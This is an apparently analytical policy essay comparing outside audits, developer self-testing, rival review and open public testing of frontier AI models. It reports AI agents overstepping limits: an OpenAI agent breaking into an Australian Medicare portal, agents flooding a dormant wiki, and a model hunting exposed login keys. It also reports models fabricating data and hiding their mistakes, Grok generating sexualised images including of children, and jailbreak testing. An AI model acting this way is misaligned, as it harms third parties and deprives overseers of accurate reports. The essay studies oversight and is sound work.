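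One reply to the lack of agreed standards is that auditors can check a company's claims without them. If a company says that it tested a model on 500 biology questions with the model's filters off, an auditor can look at the records and rerun some of the questions. Standards may also develop from such audits as auditors learn which methods catch real faults. The lack of standards is a good reason not to give certified companies special protection in court, and California decided against giving it. It is a weaker reason to delay a registry, since the agency can tighten the rules later.

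Finding enough auditors may be harder. A second-level audit of one developer might need people who understand hacking, biology, machine learning and corporate records, and many of these people already work for AI companies. MultiState points out that Illinois gave the field about a year and a half to prepare. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialist subcontractors, and that an accreditation programme could certify firms for particular kinds of work. A small firm might then qualify to test for biological risks without knowing accounting.

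Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules automatically meet the independence standards in California's AB 1405 and largely meet its rules on reports. This could bring large accounting firms into the market quickly. Accountants are good at checking whether a company followed its procedures, but few could tell whether a model had a hidden ability to write malware, so they would need to hire people who could.

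Britain plans to start with individual auditors, according to the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025). The department considered certifying auditors' methods or accrediting whole firms, but thought standards were too immature for either to work yet. It decided to bring together interested organisations to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills auditors need, and guidance on what information they should be able to see. These could later support a professional register. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

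The government counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in Britain in 2024, but only 84 of them specialised in it, and checking a bank's loan software is very different from investigating a frontier developer. Signing a code of ethics is also easy, so a register would have more force if auditors could lose their livelihoods for signing a misleading report, as accountants can. That would require customers or the law to insist on registered auditors.

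### What a certificate may hide

Even a competent audit can mislead people who see only the result. Brundage and colleagues point to an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. Suppose an auditor spends three weeks with a model and finds no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The company then advertises the model as "independently audited". A school might think this means the model is safe for children, which the auditor never tested.

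California has tried to prevent some of this. Under SB 813 the agency must state on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, and AB 1405 requires a similar notice about auditors. But few people who see an advertisement will look up either notice, and only the client receives the part of the auditor's report that lists what the audit left out. A simple remedy would be to require any company that advertises an audit to publish that list and the level of assurance.

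Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the board that inspects America's financial auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. AB 1405 provides weaker oversight. California's agency may investigate a registered auditor after receiving a report of misconduct, and can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general, but has no duty to inspect audits routinely. New York City also relied on complaints, and received two in two years. California may not get many more, because the people best placed to notice a lenient audit will usually be the auditor's own staff and the client who benefited from it.

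## The case for leaving testing to the developers

Letting AI companies test their own models would get round the shortage of outside auditors, and the Trump administration broadly prefers this. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official who said the companies have the most expertise. The official added that if the companies find the situation so dire, they have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

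### Why developers might be the best testers

From the first day of training, a developer has every kind of access that outside testers must negotiate for. It also has far more computing power. OpenAI has searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for past misbehaviour, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), while METR struggled to get through about 1,300 transcripts.

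Developers can also study real conversations. OpenAI has AI models read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and pick out those in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. An outside tester would have to invent such conversations, and might not think of the ones that matter.

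A developer can act on what it finds without waiting for a regulator or a court. In July 2026 OpenAI took a misbehaving internal model offline while it built new safeguards. It then published what the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, called "one hell of a candid report". OpenAI later paused the training of its Astra model for two weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of another model over safety concerns. Pauses cost a company money and let its rivals catch up, so they are better evidence of good faith than statements are.

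The argument from reputation is weaker, because customers only punish failures they hear about. A hospital that reads about a chatbot leaking patients' records will probably buy a different one, which gives the developer a reason to find the leak first. But the developer can also protect its reputation by saying little.

Curi also reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing outside evaluators too close to the leading companies. That worry is reasonable, but it is a weak reason to leave testing to the companies themselves, which are even less independent.

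### Published tests and the White House accord

The oldest form of self-testing is the system card that a developer publishes with a new model. Some of this testing is extensive. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which companies describe their own practices, OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside red-teamers had tested GPT-4o before its release in 2024. Together they spoke 45 languages, and they had access to versions of the model for several months. But as with anything a company publishes about itself, readers can't see what a system card leaves out.

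The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, holds that outside assessors can complement internal testing but not replace it. They can lend expertise or staff, check the developer's tests and reasoning, or try different methods. If a company has promised extra security for any model that scores at least 50% on a test of dangerous biology, and its staff measure 48%, an outside rerun would be worth paying for, because a small error could change whether the model needs the extra security.

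The Forum leaves it to the developer to decide when to call in the assessors. Yet its own description of reruns is a good argument against relying on internal tests alone. It acknowledges that reruns often reveal subtle but important problems, such as mistakes in how the developer set up the test, biased scoring, or results that depend on small changes in a prompt's wording. A company that never invites anyone to rerun its tests may miss these problems.

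On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported. The text runs to fewer than 400 words. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

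1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards, and should stop them from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

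The companies were already doing some of this, or had promised to. The accord may still change practices at the companies that were doing least. It also informs a board committee, so directors can't easily claim later that nobody told them. But none of the four layers involves telling the public what the auditor found. Microsoft, which develops its own models, did not sign.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed that by the end of the month they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for the controls, and that they would have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment on the board committee is even weaker, since each company only "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January,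 according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### When rivals test each other

In July 2026 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, proposed that leading developers review one another's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). In September he suggested that American and Chinese developers could do this for each other. After signing the accord, he said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The phrase describes his own proposal better than the accord, which doesn't ask rivals to examine each other's models.

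A rival developer has the specialists and computers that most outside testers lack, and no reason to flatter a competitor's model. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results that August. They tested through the API with some safeguards switched off, which gave them more access than customers have, but they could not look inside the models.

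Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, found no egregious misbehaviour in any model. OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini showed more worrying behaviour than comparable Claude models, particularly in going along with harmful requests. OpenAI's report on its half of the exercise found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more wrong.

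Anthropic published a result that favoured its competitor, so rivals can evidently be fair. Each company also learned how its models did on tests it had not written. This is useful because a developer may spend months fixing the problems its own tests find, and its models then do well on those tests but perhaps not on others.

The exercise was an easy case, though, because the models were already on sale, so a bad result could embarrass a company but not delay a launch. It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated it. Rival review had not become routine by September 2026, when Curi found that some people thought Musk's version unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

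Before a release, a rival would have much more to gain. If Google were reviewing an OpenAI model due out a week before its own, and asked for three more weeks to look into a strange result, the public couldn't tell whether Google was being careful or buying time. The companies might also go easy on each other, since one that writes a harsh review can expect a harsh review in return. Publishing the tests and the raw results would make both kinds of cheating harder, but it would also show every other competitor what an unreleased model can do.

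### How promptly companies have disclosed incidents

Self-testing protects outsiders only if companies tell them about the failures. OpenAI has the longest public record of incidents, partly because it has reported so much, so judging it by the number of incidents would be unfair. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed that testing went wrong.

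OpenAI responded fairly quickly to the July attack on Hugging Face, disclosing the break-in and letting in METR's investigators before the end of the month. But Hugging Face had its own staff and its own reasons to speak, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet for long.

OpenAI was slower to disclose an episode in which its agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German website for software developors that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective pieced together the deleted pages and published their report on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites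 a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks and kept the episode hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that attack had harmed another company's security, while the wiki posts had looked to it like a research finding.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the framework OpenAI published on 16 September for reporting such behaviour. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI will report a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally complex cases involving third parties, will take longer. OpenAI can delay the details for security or legal reasons, or to let others fix a flaw. An employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can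 appeal to senior leadership, but this is less of a safeguard if senior leaders themselves oppose disclosure.

The six incidents published with the framework are the kind that only a developer is likely to notice. One model searched GitHub for login keys that people had exposed by accident, and made up earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. During training, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide their mistakes and invented missing historical data. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says that the company observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, so OpenAI may not have noticed it until much later.

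None of the six was the most serious case OpenAI then had on file. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards, which had been asked to research medical spending, had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It took both public and non-public data. Emails and texts that the government later gave to parliament, which Information Age set out as a timeline, show how long the news took to travel:

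| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
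| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of it | 92 |

The first 54 days are the easiest to excuse, since OpenAI had to find one incident among billions of runs. The next 29 are much harder to explain, because OpenAI knew by then that its agent had entered a foreign government's computers. When it did write to the government, it used an inbox meant for tips from the public. The government then took nine days to tell its own leader, so OpenAI was not responsible for the whole delay. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, but for nearly three months the agency had no chance to check this or fix the security flaw. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, publicly complained that OpenAI had taken too long.

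OpenAI had a good reason to leave Medicare out of its announcement on 16 September, because Australian staff had confirmed the flaw only the day before and might not have finished repairing it. But the new framework would probably not have sped up the email. A break-in at a government agency would normally go on the slowest track, which has no fixed deadline, so the firmest deadlines apply to incidents that affected nobody outside OpenAI. A separate promise to warn any victim privately within, say, two days would fix this without giving attackers any information.

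### Promises that depend on goodwill

Henry Papadatos, who directs the safety group SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies are doing is good but "only based on their goodwill". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked in New Vision's report who will punish a company that ignores the accord. The accord itself gives nobody that role. The same month, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for compulsory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models, but the United States, Britain and China did not sign.

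Developers' goodwill is also likely to run out when people need it most. Suppose a developer has fallen two months behind its rivals and is about to sell shares to the public, and its testers find that a new model sometimes deceives users. The company would have far more to lose by reporting this than it would have had a year earlier. It could break the published promise that applied to this case while keeping all the others, and outsiders might never find out.

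The best reply is that public promises seldom stay purely voluntary. Barbry himself thinks such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", and according to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law. Some promises are already backed by law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how the company reports on its models and on serious incidents, and its Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with EU rules, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Under those rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. An employee who objects can also cite a written promise.

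This reply has a lot of merit, especially in the United States, where Congress has passed none of the bills that would require testing and the choice for now may be between voluntary promises and none. But promises work best where a regulator can enforce them. When OpenAI said after the wiki incident that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had already signed one. The EU's code of practice gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. If the code covered the Medicare breach, which is uncertain because the victim was Australian, OpenAI would have had to report it to European officials by about 17 August, more than three weeks before it emailed Australia.

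## The case for open testing by citizens, researchers and journalists

The Nightingale Collective needed no agreement with OpenAI to reveal what the company's agents had done to an old German wiki, and supporters of open testing want more work of this kind. Officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, and a company can decline to invite METR back, but nobody can silence every academic, journalist and curious customer at once. (Companies can make life difficult for any one of them, and some do.)

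A crowd of testers also looks for harms that a single body might not think of. CAISI mostly studied threats to national security, and even a much larger institute would employ few illustrators or speakers of rare languages. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders found in models already on sale, including some that appear only in languages with little training data. It also cites an artist who found that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem".

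### Three counts of Grok's images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can publicly ask it to alter photographs. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women and children. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

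Because Grok posted its answers in public, outsiders could collect and count them without xAI's help. AI Forensics, a non-profit funded by foundation grants, published an early count on 5 January. For this audit, *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) gathered 20,000 images that about 8,500 users had requested. Google's Gemini model labelled each image for the apparent age and gender of anyone in it and for how much they were wearing. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. In a separate sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95% were replies, and almost all of the replies came from someone other than the original poster.

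The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and The New York Times each made their own count. The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection.

| | AI Forensics | Center for Countering Digital Hate | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 20,000, drawn at random | 525,000 |
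| When Grok posted them | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | Anyone in revealing clothing or a sexual position, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | Women in sexual images |
| Share of images | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Children in such images | 30 (0.15%) | 101 (0.5%) | No count |

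The AI Forensics and Times results are closer than they first appear. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, so about 43% of all the images (0.53 × 0.81) showed women in minimal clothing. The Times's figure was 41%, though it covered different dates and used different definitions.

The figure for children is less certain. The centre's 101 images came from a sample of 20,000 out of about 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each sampled image represents about 230 on X, so the estimated total is roughly 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and errors in guessing ages could put it outside that range. The AI Forensics rate would give only about 7,000, though that sample ended on 1 January, when the surge in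 images had barely begun.

People who repeat the number tend to leave out these doubts. The figure of 23,000 was the middle of a range, and the centre had counted sexualised images of people who looked like children, without applying any country's legal definition. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

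### What X and the regulators did

X first restricted Grok on 8 January, three days after AI Forensics published its audit, by limiting image creation to paying users. About a week later, it said that nobody could use Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Victims and several governments were also complaining by then, so it's impossible to say how much the audit contributed. The two larger counts came out on 22 January, after both restrictions, so they can't have caused either.

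The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that an investigation had found such images still on xAI's platform.

Regulators have been slower than X. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case on 12 January, citing "widespread reports" (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, and later that month it announced its own test of Grok on X, using accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In October it narrowed the case to illegal content. The European Commission announced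 an investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). By early December neither regulator had reached a decision on Grok, though a new EU ban on "nudification" tools had just taken effect.

The three careful counts led, at most, to a quick and partial fix by the company, but that is still more than X's own risk assessments achieved. Within days, outsiders with 20,000 pictures and a cheap AI model had a better idea of the problem than those assessments showed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports had mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

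But they had an unusual advantage because Grok was publishing its output. Nobody outside OpenAI can count the pictures that ChatGPT makes in private conversations. A tester who wants to know what a private chatbot will do normally has to send it requests herself.

### Terms of service, account bans and lawsuits

Sending those requests may break the company's rules. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of what a safety tester does, such as bypassing a model's safeguards or provoking it into hate speech. The companies wrote these terms to deter abuse, but a ban on asking for malware also applies to academics checking whether the model would write it.

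A company's simplest response to testing is to close the tester's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist who had studied its copying. It also blocked his credit cards and email addresses. He had to pay for each new account and soon lost hundreds of dollars. If a researcher's other projects depend on the same account, the threat of suspension alone may be enough to deter testing.

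Two American laws add the risk of a lawsuit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond what the owner allowed. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets round a technical barrier protecting a copyrighted work. If a tester finds a string of odd characters that makes a chatbot ignore its safety training, the company might argue that she exceeded her authorised access and bypassed a protection on its software. Whether a court would agree is very uncertain, but she would have to pay a lawyer to defend her.

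Musk brought such a lawsuit in 2023, when he sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over how it had collected data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending when the centre published its count of Grok's images. After The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Longpre and colleagues report that some testers avoid sensitive subjects or share their findings only with friends. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among testers, so it doesn't show how many others never started testing. But it suggests that the rules discourage honest testers more than dishonest ones, who have no reason to follow them.

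### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make two promises. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue anyone who tests the company's models in good faith and follows a published policy on reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise such testers' accounts, to offer them an appeal, and to restore accounts suspended by mistake. Both would cover testing for any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, including bias and hate speech as well as security holes.

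Criminals might claim to be researchers. The legal promise handles this fairly well because it protects people according to what they did. Someone who used a jailbreak to defraud pensioners could not show afterwards that he had followed the reporting policy. The technical promise is harder to keep because an automatic filter must block or allow an account immediately, and the wording of a request doesn't reveal whether it came from a fraudster or a professor.

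Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, or reviewing suspensions quickly. Under advance approval, testers would again need permission, though from a body the company doesn't control. A freelance journalist might know nobody at a trusted university, so quick review of suspensions probably matters more for open testing.

No company can promise protection from criminal law. In some countries, asking a model for certain images is a crime whatever the reason, so someone who tests whether an image generator will produce sexual pictures of children could be prosecuted. Longpre and colleagues want governments to write clear guidance and, where appropriate, exemptions for such testing. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a test for racial bias is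 not obviously security research. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI summarised, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law needs to cover tests for bias explicitly.

OpenAI adopted part of the proposal before Longpre and colleagues published it. After reading a draft, it extended its safe harbour from ordinary security work to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the limits remained vague. Anthropic and Meta also had safe harbours in March 2024, but only for traditional security flaws. Each company also reserved the right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, which leaves testers poorly protected when their findings embarrass the company.

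### Reporting flaws

Testers who find a fault also need to know whom to tell. Ordinary software has established rules for whom to notify and how long to wait before publishing. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that he had no such procedure for AI, so he wrote a paper and put it online. He said it is often unclear who should hear first, because a flaw in a model affects every business that builds on it. For example, if a certain phrase makes a model output private training data, the developer needs to know, and so do a bank and a clinic whose chatbots run on that model.

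Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure, modelled on the rules for software. Developers would publish fuller descriptions of what each model is for, and an adjudication process would settle disputes over whether something counts as a flaw, which is often unclear in AI. A chatbot that leaks a password is plainly faulty, but a developer and a tester may disagree about one that gives gloomier career advice to women. In 2025 Longpre and others proposed a shared system with standard report forms, company programmes that accept every kind of flaw, and a central body to pass each report to everyone it affects.

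There are already public records of AI failures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, logged the Grok images in its incident monitor as *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). But the monitor records harm that has already been in the news, while a reporting system should ideally get the bank and the clinic to fix their chatbots before the faults make the news.

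### What Europe's Digital Services Act gives researchers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some outsiders a legal right to data. Under Article 40(12), very large platforms and search engines must let qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits, use publicly accessible data to study "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data.

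The right has worked unevenly. In June 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a European watchdog, asked X for data under Article 40(12) to detect posts and apps that promote nudification tools. X replied that the application did not show a link to systemic risks in the EU. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X had rejected many other requests in exactly the same words, and that it never answered AlgorithmWatch's complaint. Apple and Google made their app store data fairly easy to get. Meta provided a tool, but its rules were burdensome, and some made it harder to report findings.

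At the end of 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Marsh called it positive but hesitant. The fine came too late for AlgorithmWatch to have its detection system running on X before the Grok images appeared.

Whether the DSA covers a chatbot depends on how it is built into other services. The DSA covers Grok on X because X is a very large platform. ChatGPT came under the strictest rules on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated it a very large search engine, and it has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, so researchers have no such right to data from smaller chatbots, however risky they are.

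The right may turn out to be narrow even for ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the new duties apply to its search function, and they expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising ChatGPT. ChatGPT conversations are also private, so researchers can request much less public data than they can from X. Vetted researchers might get more under Article 40(4), such as figures on how often ChatGPT's search sends users to fake pharmacies. But the article covers only access to data and does not give them a right to send the service forbidden prompts.

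### Public leaderboards

Millions of people have taken part in a simpler kind of open testing on the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that also suits chess and other games. As on CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of contests.

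Arena's users keep asking new questions, so developers can't memorise the test, and thousands of strangers are harder to influence than one examiner. But voters reward answers they like, which may not be the most accurate or the safest, and developers care a great deal about the ranking.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited Arena using records of about two million contests between 243 models. They found that some developers were testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Academic laboratories tested none. (Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.)

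Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the models are equally good. Suppose Meta had entered 27 identical models with a true score of 1,200, and that luck typically moved each measured score by 10 points either way. The highest of the 27 scores would on average be about 1,220, while a rival who entered the same model once would expect 1,200.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model on Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

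LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error, which was about 20 points each way. That's true, but a developer who picks the highest score benefits from this error. LMArena argued more convincingly that the gain is small. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 tests would add only about 11 points once each version had 3,000 votes, and that new votes would then erode this gain. Singh and colleagues had used a simulation to suggest much larger gains, but LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. *The Leaderboard Illusion* itself gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

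If the versions really differ, choosing the best one is partly legitimate, and LMArena said it was good to help developers find their best models. But the best model on Arena may not be the one the public gets. In April 2025 LMArena said that Meta had entered a special version of Llama 4, customised to appeal to human voters, and should have made this clearer. In the same statement, quoted in Willison (2025), LMArena promised to test the version that people could download.

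Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 open-weight models shared under a third. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the same training might help less with human voters.

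Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has done neither. Its rules of April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions anonymously, receive the results in private and withdraw a model before the test is finished. Arena did make other changes:

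- It marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release.
- It keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found 205 that it dropped without saying so.
- A developer that wants a score published shortly before a model's release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model.

The last rule directly addresses what happened with Llama 4. The preliminary label is weaker, because newspapers report a new model's rank in the week it comes out and few readers will check a month later whether the rank has changed.

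Epoch AI, a research group, and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for buyers, use set tasks instead of public votes like Arena's. Both run benchmarks themselves and combine the results of several into an index. Wrong answers get no marks, however charming they are, and a model has to do well on many kinds of task to reach the top. Testers can also use the same version that customers get. But developers can train their models for tests they know are coming, and an index of mathematics, science and programming wouldn't have shown that Grok was undressing children in images.

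### What open-weight models add

LMArena could check Meta's claims about Llama 4 because Meta had published the weights. Anyone with suitable computers can run such checks on an open-weight model. Longpre and colleagues found that testers liked Meta's earlier Llama models partly because nobody could close their accounts for breaking the rules. A university can keep a copy for years, retrain it, examine its internal workings as it runs, and let others repeat the work on the same model, which is seldom possible with a commercial chatbot.

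Legal obstacles can remain even when a model's weights are published. The Llama 2 licence ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in an intellectual property lawsuit. An artist who found her own drawings in the output could therefore lose the right to use the model by suing, although Meta could not delete the copy on her computer.

Open-weight models are also good for learning how to test. Researchers can plant a fault in one, see which methods find it, and then use those methods on other models. If a certain kind of prompt gets past the safeguards of several open models, it's worth trying on Claude or ChatGPT.

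Testers who find a flaw in an open model still have to check for it in closed models, because the companies behind those models use different training data and add their own filters and hidden instructions. Claude may lack a flaw found in Kimi K3 and have others that no open model shares. The most capable models are also usually closed. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking, so the public can fully examine a dangerous ability only some months after a closed model first has it.

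## What outsiders can and cannot learn without inside access

Supporters of open testing assume that people with an ordinary customer's account can find most of the faults that matter. Supporters of embedded evaluators and deep audits doubt this, and want testers to see a model's internals and a company's records as well. Both are partly right, because a customer's account is enough to find faults that show up often but much less useful for finding faults that are rare or that the model has learned to conceal.

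### Rare faults

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a fraction p of its conversations. Any one conversation goes well with probability 1 − p. If a tester holds n separate conversations, all of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so she sees the fault at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To make that 95%, she needs

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

If a fault occurs with a small probability p in each conversation, a tester needs about n = 3/p conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small and ln 0.05 is about −3. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations therefore takes about 300,000 trials to find. A service with a billion conversations a day would produce it about 10,000 times daily.

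The costs below are based on illustrative prices of one cent for a short conversation and two dollars for a long task in which an agent browses the web or writes software. The figure of one billion conversations is also illustrative.

| How often the fault occurs | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost at 1 cent each | Cost at $2 each | Times a day in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
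| Once in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $6,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Once in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | $60,000 | 100,000 |
| Once in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 | $600,000 | 10,000 |
| Once in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $30,000 | $6,000,000 | 1,000 |

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, collected 143,955 short answers for $29.92, or about a fiftieth of a cent each, mostly from small open-weight models. At that price, 300,000 trials would cost about $60, so a student could look for quite rare faults in a small model.

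Few outsiders, however, could afford to look for rare faults in long agent tasks. Faults in these tasks can also do the most harm, since an agent may be able to spend money or break into a computer. The $600,000 in the table is 1.5 times the value of the free model use that went into METR's investigation at OpenAI. A developer can instead search through tasks that its agents have already run.

A tester can use the same formula to interpret a clean result. If she finds no faults in n trials, she can say with 95% confidence that the fault occurs in less than 3/n of cases. A charity with $1,000 can run 500 agent tasks at $2 each. If all 500 go well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or six in every thousand tasks.

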